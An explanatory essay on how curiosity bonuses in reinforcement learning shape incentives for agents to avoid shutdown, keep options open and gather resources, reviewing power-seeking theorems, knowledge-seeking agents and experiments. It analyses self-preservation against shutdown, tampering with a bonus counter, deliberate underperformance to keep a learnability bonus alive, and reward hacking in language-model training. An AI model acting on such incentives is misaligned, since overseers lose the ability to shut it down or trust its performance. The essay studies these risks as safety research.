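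Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this dependence on sign for safety. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also pose a risk, since somebody would have to give it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct.

### Bonuses that depend on a learner

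If the agent's model and beliefs stop updating at shutdown, learning progress and information gain are both 0 from then on. An agent can earn either bonus only while it is learning, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown for as long as it can still learn.

Prediction error is different, because a model that has stopped learning still makes errors. Suppose the shutdown state shows a blank screen that the model has never seen, and the error on it starts at 1. If the model keeps learning, the error soon falls to 0. If the model stops learning but the program keeps calculating the reward, the error stays at 1 and shutting down returns 10. Rotating through the rooms returns 5.70 if the error in each room follows the invented learning curve used earlier (1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, then 0.1 from the fifth visit on). So the robot shuts down if a frozen model keeps generating rewards, but stays on if shutdown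 ends them.

The same learning curve gives learning progress of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on the first four visits to a room, and nothing after that. Rotating is no longer the best plan, because progress in a room speeds up after the first visit. The robot does better by visiting each room three times in a row, then each room once more. That plan has a return of 1.69, against 1.60 for strict rotation. An agent that seeks learning progress may therefore stay in one place because it is improving there, and leave when the improvement slows.

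Over a robot's whole life, the learning progress from one room adds up to the initial error minus the final error, which is 0.9 in this example. The bonus therefore runs out, unless the model forgets. If the model loses what it knew about room a while the robot is in room b, the robot can return and earn the bonus again for relearning it. The bonus subtracts nothing for the forgetting, because it compares errors only before and after an update on what the robot is looking at. A robot whose model forgets could therefore have a reason to stay switched on indefinitely, even in a small world that never changes.

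Information gain can run out before the robot has seen every room. Suppose each room has a lamp that is permanently red or green, and the robot thinks the two colours equally likely. If the colours are independent, the robot gains one bit the first time it sees each lamp, and touring the rooms gives a return of 2.71 bits, as with the first-visit bonus. If the robot knows that all three lamps match, it learns every colour in the first room and gains nothing from visiting the other two. A count bonus would still reward both visits.

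Unpredictable noise, like the coin tosses in the earlier example, can keep a prediction-error agent in one place for good.

### When options and resources are worth having

A novelty bonus rewards keeping an option open only if that option has some bonus left to collect. Suppose the door of room c locks behind the robot, while rooms a and b remain connected. With a first-visit bonus, going to c first returns 1 and going there last returns 2.71. The robot therefore visits a and b before entering c, and loses nothing by being locked in. With a square-root bonus, it alternates between a and b until it has visited each about five times, then enters c for good. It gives up the bonuses that remain in a and b, but it gains more from a new room than from two familiar ones.

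Hayashi and Takahashi support their claim that curiosity itself leads to power-seeking with an example of two regions that offer the same short-term reward. One region offers both more control and more potential for discovery, and an agent that seeks empowerment chooses it. Because control and discovery go together in this example, it cannot show which of them a curious agent would prefer. If the region with many actions were completely familiar and the region with few actions were not, an agent rewarded for information gain would choose the region with few actions.

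Some intrinsic rewards do reward options directly. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent earns more when its actions, and the states that follow from them, are harder to predict. An agent that follows the principle avoids death because a dead agent has few or no actions to choose from. In the version of the fork with no way back, a robot in a room can choose evenly among three places, which earns it log 3, or about 1.10, per step. In the shutdown state it earns 0. At γ = 0.9 the best policy shuts down with a probability of only 1 in 59,050. (The probability isn't zero, because never choosing an action would make the robot's choices slightly more predictable.)

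This figure assumes that the robot stays in a single state once it is off. If the switched-off robot instead drifted at random among ten equally likely states, the formula would give it log 10 per step, and the best policy would shut it down more than 99.99% of the time. Kiefer similarly argues that these agents can seem goal-directed only because of a "survival instinct" implicit in how the model separates actions from states. A designer who uses such a reward therefore has to decide which changes in the world count as the agent's own.

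Resources matter to a curious agent if they give it more steps or access to more places. Suppose the robot's battery will last three more steps. Using a charger takes one step, earns no bonus, and provides enough energy for the next thirty steps. Once the battery is empty, the robot earns no more bonuses.

| Bonus and surroundings | Return without charging | Return with charging |
|---|---|---|
| First-visit, three rooms | 2.71 | 2.44 |
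| First-visit, ten rooms | 2.71 | 5.86 |
| Square-root count, three rooms | 2.71 | 5.77 |

With a first-visit bonus, the robot charges only if it cannot otherwise reach all the new rooms, and it gains nothing from energy beyond what it needs to reach them. A square-root bonus rewards every further step, but discounting quickly shrinks the value of later steps. At γ = 0.9, replacing the thirty-step charge with an unlimited supply would add only about 0.1 to the robot's return. Neither bonus depends on whether somebody else needs the energy, so any restraint in taking it would have to come from another part of the reward.

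The energy-limited worlds that Belikov proposes would also test whether scarcity breaks up fixed habits, because an agent that had settled in front of a noise source would have to leave it to recharge.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gains from using more computing power to train its predictive model, because the model improves sooner and may end up with a lower error. For an agent rewarded for prediction error, the extra training reduces the bonus. That agent could still gain from using computing power for planning, for example to find places its model predicts badly.

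### Agents that seek knowledge

The most direct formal work on curiosity and survival is in the literature on universal AI, which studies idealised agents. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility of a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments still consistent with h. The agent plans only for how much it will know at a single moment a fixed number of steps ahead, and that moment moves forward with each step the agent takes.

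Under that definition, the agent, unlike a discounting one, doesn't care whether it learns a fact early or late, as long as it learns it before the deadline. It would also lose little by being destroyed just before the deadline, because its history would still rule out the same environments. But the deadline keeps moving, so the agent has a reason to stay operational in the near future as long as there is more to learn.

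Ring and Orseau also describe an agent that seeks only to survive, meaning to keep its own code unchanged. They argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. In their example, one action deletes the agent's code for a single step. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action had become harmless. They expect the knowledge-seeking agent to keep exploring, though more timidly than if it could not die.

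In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for fake inputs because it already knows what it would put in them and would learn nothing. He also warns against confusing seeking knowledge with wanting to predict everything correctly. An agent that wants correct predictions could jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because its predictions there would be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives that trap no value. Shutdown is such a trap if observations continue afterwards, so a bonus for being accurate can favour shutdown where a bonus for becoming more accurate does not.

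*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a later agent that seeks information gain in worlds that include chance. The paper shows that this agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is probably the strongest formal support for the claim that curiosity favours survival, at least while there is still something to learn outside the trap.

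A seemingly small change of formula can remove this caution. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares the information-gain agent with one that seeks high entropy in its observations. If the probabilities of the next observation add up to less than 1 and nobody rescales them, the entropy-seeking agent may fail to seek knowledge at all. On the reading of Martin and colleagues, the missing probability is the chance of death. Suppose an action kills the agent half the time and otherwise shows it something it fully expects. The usual entropy term, −p log₂ p with p = 1/2, still gives this action half a bit. An agent with that formula could earn a bonus for risking its life when it had nothing to learn by it. (This example is an original illustration of how the formula can go wrong.)

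### Exploration that destroys the explorer

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, meaning agents that in every computable environment eventually do as well as is still possible from their current position. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, and both outcomes leave it with fewer options. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

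The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. It then runs roughly as follows.

1. Take any course of action the agent has tried n times, such as jumping off a ledge.
2. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more jump leads to maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop after n jumps. This holds for every n.
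4. If the opportunity keeps recurring and each jump destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving k jumps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

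Cohen and colleagues apply their result to three existing agents, two of which explore by seeking information gain, as Orseau's agents do. The conflict with the claim about survival is less sharp than it first appears, because these two agents seek information gain only while they are exploring, and they must keep trying everything regardless of the danger to meet the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, which concerns reward. An agent that maximises information gain over its own future doesn't have to do this, and it counts its destruction as a loss of everything it could still have learned. The proof also uses an imaginary environment with unlimited reward, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for an agent that values only knowledge.

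They note that AIXI, which maximises expected reward and has no such guarantee, may stop exploring, and they consider this reasonable. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the reward never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.455, which is below the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying it.

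A curious agent that considers its own future may still accept considerable danger. Suppose a robot walks down an endless corridor where each new room earns a reward of 1. At every step it can instead choose a hazardous room, which earns 2 but has a 5% chance of destroying the robot before it collects anything. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected return is 10 if the robot always avoids the hazardous rooms and 13.1 if it always chooses them. It therefore chooses them every time, and its chance of still running after fifty steps is below 8%. At γ = 0.99, avoiding them returns 100 and choosing them returns only 31.9, so the robot avoids them. The highest risk worth taking for a single hazardous room is 1 in 11 at γ = 0.9 and 1 in 101 at γ = 0.99. A high discount factor does not protect an asymptotically optimal agent in the same way, because the theorem makes no assumption about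 how the agent discounts.

An agent can also become more reckless as it learns. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a real risk of death, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because it never observes the cases in which it dies. Suppose the robot in the corridor initially assigns a 50% probability to the hazardous rooms being harmless and 50% to each carrying a 5% risk of death. After surviving twenty of them, it would put the probability that they are dangerous at 26%, even if they are dangerous.

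Even an agent rewarded only for information may try the off switch. The robot with the three independent lamps does so if doors lead back to the fork and it doesn't know whether the switch works. Pressing the switch yields one bit if the robot keeps running, and nothing if the switch works, because the robot's learner stops. Pressing the switch first is worth 1.72 bits, never pressing it is worth 2.71, and touring the rooms before pressing it is worth 3.04. So the robot presses the switch last, when it has nothing else to learn. This doesn't contradict the result about traps, because by then the trap doesn't keep the robot from learning anything else.

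Cohen and colleagues propose to make exploration safer by leaving it to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. This protects the agent only if the mentor avoids the relevant dangers. It also means that Mentee is curious mainly about what the mentor does and what happens as a result.

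### The incentives of each bonus

The entries in the table assume a foreseeing agent for which shutdown ends both the payments and the learning, except where they state otherwise.

| Bonus | Staying in operation | Keeping options open | Gathering resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-visit | Favoured while unseen places remain. Then a tie, or a reason to shut down if entering shutdown pays | Favoured only for options that lead to unseen places | Favoured up to the amount needed to reach those places |
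| Square-root count | Always favoured. If shutdown keeps paying and counting, favoured only until the other places are familiar enough | Favoured, but the agent may trade several familiar places for a new one | Favoured if resources buy more steps or more places, with shrinking gains |
| State entropy | Favoured if the agent can keep moving among several states | Favoured if the agent can divide its time among the extra states | Favoured if resources let it keep moving or reach more states |
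| Prediction error | Favoured while errors remain. Reversed if a frozen model keeps generating large errors after shutdown | Favoured until the agent finds a lasting source of error that pays more than the alternatives | Favoured for energy and planning, but not for improving the predictive model |
| Information gain | Favoured while there is more to learn. The agent may risk shutdown if the attempt is informative enough | Favoured only if the options lead to facts the agent cannot infer from what it knows | Favoured if resources reveal facts that are otherwise out of reach |
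| Learning progress | Favoured while the model can improve, which may be indefinitely if it forgets | Favoured for places where the model can still improve | Favoured if resources speed up learning or allow more of it |
| Maximum occupancy | Favoured if the agent stays in one state after shutdown | Favoured by definition, since varied actions earn the reward | Favoured if resources widen the choice of actions or prolong it |

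## Judging a policy produced by training

The planners discussed so far choose the best plan for some version of their bonus. Real agents get their behaviour from training, which stops after a finite time, covers only part of the world, and often uses bonuses that have since run out. The resulting policy may not be optimal for the reward it was trained on, or for any other reward except a constant one, under which every policy is optimal. Theorems about optimal policies therefore don't directly cover it, even if the reward is fixed. Theorems based on retargetability might apply, because they don't require optimality.

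### Training as the decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision-making procedure. Training turns a parameter θ into a policy, and the result depends partly on chance because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration are random. Their counting theorem applies if permuting θ reliably moves the trained agent from a set of outcomes A, such as shutdown, to a set B, such as the rooms.

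They prove this for one small training process. An agent has five actions with fixed rewards and makes 100 trials. In each trial it explores at random with probability ε, and otherwise repeats the action that has looked best so far. After training it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. It finds the best action with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100},$$

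which is about 92% for ε = 0.1. Swapping two rewards therefore nearly always swaps what the agent learns to do, and the four-to-one count for an exact maximiser also holds for this learner. With only ten trials the same formula guarantees just 22%, which is too low to prove anything. So the result depends on how much the agent explores, and exploration is what bonuses are for.

With a bonus, the agent trains on r + ξrᵉ, and there are at least four things that could serve as θ. (Turner and Tadepalli don't consider bonuses, so what follows is an original application of their conditions.)

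The most natural choice is the task reward r. The bonus formula then belongs to the training process, like the learning rate, and stays the same while we permute r. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether training responds to the permutation.

The bonus weight ξ is a single number, so there is nothing to permute. One could instead permute a list of possible settings, as Turner and Tadepalli do with the numbers 1 to 6. But someone would have to train six robots, one per setting, to learn that the robot shuts down under one setting and stays on under the other five, and the theorem adds no information beyond that count.

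The feature map determines what information the agent extracts from an observation. In random network distillation, the fixed network g* has randomly drawn weights, and permuted versions of them are normally equally likely, so a count over an orbit would be a real probability, unlike in most cases. But the bonus depends mainly on how familiar an observation is and hardly at all on which weights were drawn, so permuting them probably wouldn't change the agent's choice from shutdown to a room.

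That leaves the visit record. Permuting a running agent's record can produce histories that could never have happened, as we saw with the frozen bonus. The problem at the start of training is simpler, since the record is all zeros and permuting it changes nothing.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure while avoiding deadly traps. Learning agents did poorly at it for years because rewards are so rare. The question is whether a trained agent leaves the first room and so gains access to the rest of the level.

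The argument begins with an idealised agent that can bring about any screen reachable by step 1,000 and picks the one with the highest reward. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since there are more rooms, scores and combinations of items. So the agent leaves the first room for most reward functions over screens.

A real agent can't search through every sequence of 1,000 actions, and a reward with a separate number for each screen would look like noise to a human. The analysis therefore uses a reward with only four numbers, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A sword might be worth 5 and a key 2, and the agent gets the total for whatever it is carrying at the end. An agent that maximises this reward exactly still tends to leave the first room, because that room contains only a key. For every permutation of the four numbers that makes it stay,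 at least three make it leave.

DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not leave under any of the permutations. In published experiments it scored zero in this game, so it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to get out. Its rewards would all have been zero whatever the four numbers were, so changing the numbers cannot change what DQN learns.

An algorithm that can explore three more rooms and bring back a sword will stay in the first room for the key only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values sends it out for the sword, so training is retargetable. This conclusion may be too weak, because Turner and Tadepalli's list of possible inventories includes a key and a sword together, which beats a key alone whenever both are worth something. An agent that knew how to get both would leave without any swap. They expect Go-Explore, which explores much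 better, to be more retargetable still, and speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable.

An exploration bonus is one way to turn the first kind of algorithm into the second. Suppose a robot has to pass ten doors in a row to reach rooms a, b and c. Each door has one button that opens it and another that shuts the robot down for the rest of the episode. The task reward depends only on where the episode ends. Shutdown and the three rooms give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. The robot trains for 100 episodes.

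If the agent presses buttons at random, it gets through all ten doors in one episode out of 1,024 on average. The chance that it ever reaches a room during training is about 9%. Its final policy will most likely be to shut down, whichever of the 24 orders the designer chose, because it will probably have encountered no other outcome.

Suppose instead that the robot remembers which buttons worked, and gets a first-visit bonus large enough to outweigh the task reward. Even if it tries the wrong button first at every door, it enters all three rooms by episode 13. The bonus is then used up, and only the task reward matters in the remaining 87 episodes. The robot ends up in a room in 18 of the 24 orders.

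| Training process | Orders in which the trained robot tends to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|
| Task reward, random exploration | 0 of 24 |
| Task reward plus a bonus that leads it to room a only | 12 of 24 |
| Task reward plus a bonus that leads it to all three rooms | 18 of 24 |

The robot and its numbers are an original example. By the end of training, the bonus no longer directly influences where the robot goes. It only determined which places the robot knew about when the task reward began to control its behavior. This is probably the most common way that a changing bonus interacts with a power-seeking theorem, and here the bonus strengthens the tendency that the theorem attributes to the task reward.

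In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that real-world agents were not yet dangerous because they could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, rather than because they lacked a reason to resist. If that is right, better exploration removes a safeguard by letting agents learn those sequences.

### Whether the bonus washes out

The robot's training ended well after its bonus had run out. If a bonus is still fading when training ends, a conjecture by Turner and Tadepalli could help show that it eventually stops mattering. Suppose a procedure that runs for t steps approaches some limiting procedure as t grows, and the limiting procedure favours B over A by n to 1 in every orbit. They expect that "under rather mild conditions" the original procedure also does so after some finite time. One use they have in mind is to show that randomness in the starting values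 eventually stops affecting the result, and a fading bonus looks like a similar case.

They don't prove it, but part of it is easy to show. If the limiting procedure has no ties in a single orbit, then for each member of that orbit there is a time after which the trained agent favours the same side as the limit. The orbit has finitely many members, so one of these times is the latest, and after it the count is the same as in the limit.

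The argument can fail when there are ties. If the limiting procedure is indifferent between A and B, training can approach indifference from the side of A, favouring shutdown at every finite time. There may also be no single training time that is long enough for all orbits, because two rewards can be arbitrarily close together.

A small calculation shows how much this second point matters. Suppose each episode ends in one place, and the agent chooses the place with the highest value of r + ξ/√N, where N includes the upcoming visit. Let Δ be the gap in task reward between the best place and some worse one. The agent chooses the worse place only while that place's bonus exceeds Δ, so it goes there fewer than (ξ/Δ)² times. With ξ = 10 and Δ = 1, that is fewer than 100 episodes. With Δ = 0.01, it could be nearly a million, and the developer will probably stop training long before then.

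Some bonuses never wash out, however long training lasts:

- Prediction error has a floor wherever there is noise. If noise permanently adds 1.5 to what room a is worth, the robot at the fork stays on in 20 of the 24 orders instead of 18. If the noise is in the shutdown state and the program keeps paying for it, the number drops to 12.
- A state-entropy bonus recovers whenever the agent goes elsewhere.
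- If the visit counts reset at the start of each episode, the bonus is as large in the last episode as in the first.
- A developer may rescale the bonus during training to keep its average size constant. It then fades in one place relative to another, but not relative to the task reward.

In these cases the limiting procedure, if there is one, optimises a mixture of task reward and bonus. Permuting the task reward may still redirect the agent, but only if the differences in task reward outweigh the bonus.

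### Training on the bonus alone

With no task reward, training may never converge. For example, a robot with a square-root bonus in three connected rooms keeps changing which room it prefers. If the developer stops training and freezes the robot's action values, it will go to whichever room it preferred at that moment and stay there, even if it never stayed still in training. If it preferred shutdown at that moment, it will shut down.

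With a first-visit bonus, the agent gets no more reward once it has visited every state. Further training only teaches it that no action has any value. The resulting policy depends on incidental details such as the learning rate and when training stopped, so we can't predict it by counting reward functions.

Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents concerns whatever goal the agent has learned, not the reward it received. Whether it covers agents whose intrinsic rewards change depends on the reward swap in Proposition 3. The swap requires repeated visits to a state to be worth more in total than one immediate visit. For a fixed reward, this means the discounted number of visits, V, must exceed 1, and V grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

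For a bonus that shrinks, we have to replace V with the discounted total of what the visits actually pay, as a multiple of the first payment. The table does this for the earlier example of a state on a ten-step loop, which the agent first reaches on its sixth step. (Krakovna and Kramar assume a fixed reward throughout; the bonus columns are original calculations.)

| Discount factor γ | Fixed reward | Square-root count bonus | First-visit bonus |
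|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 1.93 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 4.37 | 0.95 |

The square-root bonus meets the condition, but the agent must be slightly more patient than with a fixed reward, with γ above about 0.922 instead of 0.908. The bonus's total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. So if each state has its own weight w and gives a reward of w/√N, the proof still works with the new total in place of V. If all the weights are equal, this substitution is unnecessary. A state that the agent can revisit is then worth more than shutdown from the start, so shutting down can't be optimal.

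This assumes that the agent has not visited these states before, as Krakovna and Kramar's setting does. The condition fails for familiar places. If the agent could enter a room immediately and stay there forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, then after 91 earlier visits the total discounted reward still available in that room would be less than the reward for a first visit to the shutdown state.

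A first-visit bonus never meets the condition. Its total is at most 1 and approaches 1 from below, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. The swap can then fail. Suppose the only room is three steps away, γ = 0.9, the first visit to the room is worth 10, and shutdown is worth 9. The room is worth only 8.1 after discounting, so shutting down is better. After the swap, shutdown is worth 10 and the room about 7.3. Shutting down is still better, so the swap hasn't produced the case favouring the room that the counting argument needs.

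The agent may still avoid shutdown. At the fork, touring three new rooms returned 2.71, compared with 1 for shutting down. But the higher return comes from the number of places the agent has not yet seen, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's n is the number of places it can keep returning to.

### Whether a fixed goal can express curiosity

Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, and then assume for simplicity that it amounts to a reward vector with one entry per state. It is not obvious that any vector compatible with the agent's training could mean "seek what is new". (The answer below is derived from their definitions; they do not discuss novelty.)

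The robot that rotates through rooms a, b and c can stay where it is or move to either of the other rooms at each step. Under a fixed reward, its best plan is always to go to the room with the highest reward, so a move is optimal only if no room has a higher reward than the destination. Since the robot keeps moving to each room in turn, rotating is optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward. But then staying in one room forever is also optimal, so this reward doesn't describe what the robot is doing.

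An agent with a memory is even harder to describe, because the definition of a compatible goal allows only one trained action per state. The corridor robot goes left the first time it is in the middle cell and right the second time.

Theorem 2, the result about shutdown, can still apply formally because training doesn't determine the rewards of unseen states. But the theorem is informative only if the agent has learned one of the fixed reward vectors consistent with its training, and an agent that really seeks novelty hasn't learned one.

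If the state includes the visit counts, we can express novelty by assigning a reward of 1 to every state of the form "here for the first time". This automatically satisfies one of Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, that the agent cannot return to any state from training, because the counts only go up and so no augmented state recurs. But it also means that the discounted number of visits to any state never exceeds 1, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

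Training might also produce something simpler than curiosity. If every door in training led to a new room, the robot may have learned to go through doors, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. Going through doors is a fixed goal that a reward vector can express. The theorems for fixed rewards could then cover the trained robot, even though they don't cover the bonus used to train it. Finding out whether they do would require examining the robot's behaviour.

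### Whether trained agents optimise their reward

This issue stems from an older dispute about what reinforcement learning does. Turner has argued since 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent, and Turner and Tadepalli endorse a version of this in a footnote. He holds that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it but does not by itself make reward the agent's goal. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines for noticing and picking up rubbish. The robot may later infer that pressing a certain button also delivers reward, but nothing in its training has made reward its goal, so it has no particular reason to press the button.

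In a curious agent, the bonus would then build habits such as opening doors, turning towards movement or trying unused actions. The agent need not care about the bonus, or even about novelty. Retargetability is still relevant, because the theorem requires only that different parameters train different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

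One reply to Turner is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce policies that aim for reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, training also selects for going to red objects. This answer seems right, but it leaves open which of the many possibilities training will favour.

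Another reply is that some agents optimise reward by construction. A planner, for example, searches imagined futures at every step for the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument is mainly about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning. The frozen-bonus analysis therefore still applies to a robot that plans with its current novelty network, but it may not apply to one whose policy is trained directly.

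*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accommodates several of these views. It compares the predictions that capable AIs will pursue reward itself, have a patchwork of context-dependent patterns, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI of any of these kinds could behave in a way that reinforcement learning rewards highly. The account on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some X. An agent can have many such motivations without having one coherent goal.

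We can apply this to a robot that trained on a first-visit bonus in a building where every door led somewhere new. At least three motivations would have earned it the same reward: seeking new places, going through doors, and seeking the bonus itself. They come apart in new situations:

| Motivation | A door to a familiar room | A button that stops the visit counter at zero | A door marked as leading to the off switch |
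|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks new places | Ignores it | Ignores it | Avoids it while other places are unseen |
| Goes through doors | Goes through | Ignores it | Goes through |
| Seeks the bonus | Ignores it | Presses it | Avoids it while bonuses remain |

The table is illustrative and assumes that shutdown gives no reward. Only the robot that seeks the bonus matches the foreseeing planner analysed earlier, which had a reason to tamper with its own counter. Anyone who applies that analysis to a trained robot is assuming that training produced this motivation rather than one of the others.

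Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously as a hypothesis. It is a simple goal, and it requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Other motivations that aim at whatever makes training favour a behaviour share both properties, so they are plausible too.

### Bonuses in training language models

The question now matters in practice for language models. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the concern that a model may learn to optimise its grader's judgment instead of the intended objective. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

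To test whether a model seeks reward, researchers can make it believe that the grader's preferences conflict with another requirement, such as a law. In an example from OpenAI, researchers train one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while EU law requires ordinary for-loops. They train another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes the code it believes the grader prefers, the difference between their code measures how far they seek reward.

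Other experiments examine what models learn when the reward has loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains models in four games, each with a different flaw, such as a misleading proxy metric or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learn to exploit the flaws without being told to. Whether such habits spread to other behaviour is less clear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2026 reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues of an Anthropic experiment, using open models and programming problems. The models consistently learned to cheat on the problems, but they only sometimes became misaligned in other ways, and the results varied across models and training runs.

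These experiments concern graders and loopholes, so whatever they imply about exploration bonuses is an inference. The inference is fairly direct for a bonus that a model can influence. Suppose a developer adds a learnability bonus, which rewards a model for working on problems it can solve some of the time but not always. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, the bonus might be p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero once the model has mastered the problem. With one point for each solution, the model's expected reward is

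$$p + \xi\, p(1-p).$$

For ξ up to 1, the model does best by solving the problem every time. Above that, it does better by sometimes failing on purpose. With ξ = 2, the best success rate is 75%, which earns 1.125 on average, compared with 1 for perfect work. (This is an original calculation for a simple form of the bonus.) A model that found this strategy would keep the bonus from ever disappearing. The calculation doesn't show whether training would find it, and the same question arose for DQN and the first key.

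A novelty bonus for answers unlike earlier ones raises a different problem, because a developer would normally discard both the bonus and the record of earlier answers after training. The deployed model then can't tell which answers would count as new. It may have kept a habit of varying its answers or a general preference for unusual ones, neither of which has an obvious connection with staying in operation. If the model still sought the bonus, a version of the contrastive test might reveal it. Researchers could give two copies opposite beliefs about which style of answer counts as new, and see whether each copy changes its style to match.

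## Measuring survival and option-keeping in curious agents

Several experiments show how long curious agents survive. Most were run in video games, and most date from 2018 to 2021. The agents often avoided dying, but in those games they got a new life after every death, so we may not learn much from the results about how agents would respond to an off switch.

### Games in which dying is boring

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. These included 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two 3D mazes, and a version of Pong in which curiosity drove both players. The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

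Burda and colleagues also removed the end-of-episode signal, which normally tells a learning algorithm that a game has ended and that everything afterwards is worth zero. They argue that this signal can leak information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will score highly without any curiosity. If its rewards are negative, it will try to end the game as quickly as possible. Without the signal, the value of dying includes whatever the agent will earn in its next game, so death is a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

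In practice, dying was usually boring, and the agents avoided it. Burda and colleagues explain that a new game begins in a place the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as play goes on, and running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall. In Pong with two curious players, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agents encoded the screen. In a few games, they did no better than random play, or did worse.

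These scores are only indirect evidence about survival, because an agent can earn points for many things besides staying alive. Average episode length is direct evidence, and Burda and colleagues plot it for eight Atari games and Mario. In ordinary Pong, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, so the agent seems to have been prolonging rallies instead of winning points. It may have done this to avoid a restart, or because bounces are hard to predict. The study didn't vary where the agent restarted, so the explanation that agents avoid restarts because the beginning is familiar is plausible but untested.

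### Why a restart is not a shutdown

Turner and colleagues cite this study in one sentence, to support the claim that avoiding virtual death in Atari games is instrumental to optimising curiosity. The study supports that claim for many of the games, but it is much weaker evidence about shutdown as their theorems model it, because death in these games led to a new game and so was not a terminal state.

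*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the aversion to terminal states in the theorems by the options that such states foreclose. An agent that dies in Breakout forecloses nothing, since it can reach every screen again. It only loses time. How much that matters depends on its patience. Suppose an agent is walking down an endless corridor where each new room pays 1. If it dies, it must walk through 20 familiar rooms before it reaches another new one. (The figures are original calculations.)

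| Discount factor γ | Value of carrying on | Value after a restart | Value after final shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 980 | 0 |

The impatient agent in the first row loses almost as much value from a restart as from a final shutdown. The patient agent in the last row loses 2% of its value from a restart and all of it from a final shutdown.

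A restart can even help a curious agent. If it has gone through a one-way door into a dead end, dying is its only way to reach the places it hasn't seen. An agent that learned to die whenever it got stuck would do well in these games, but this would be no evidence of whether it would accept a permanent shutdown.

### Novelty in dangerous places

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compares the two ways of treating death in agents trained on its exploration bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. Some agents counted bonuses from later games in the value of their actions, and others counted only bonuses from the current game. The agents that counted later games found more rooms, and one of them found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

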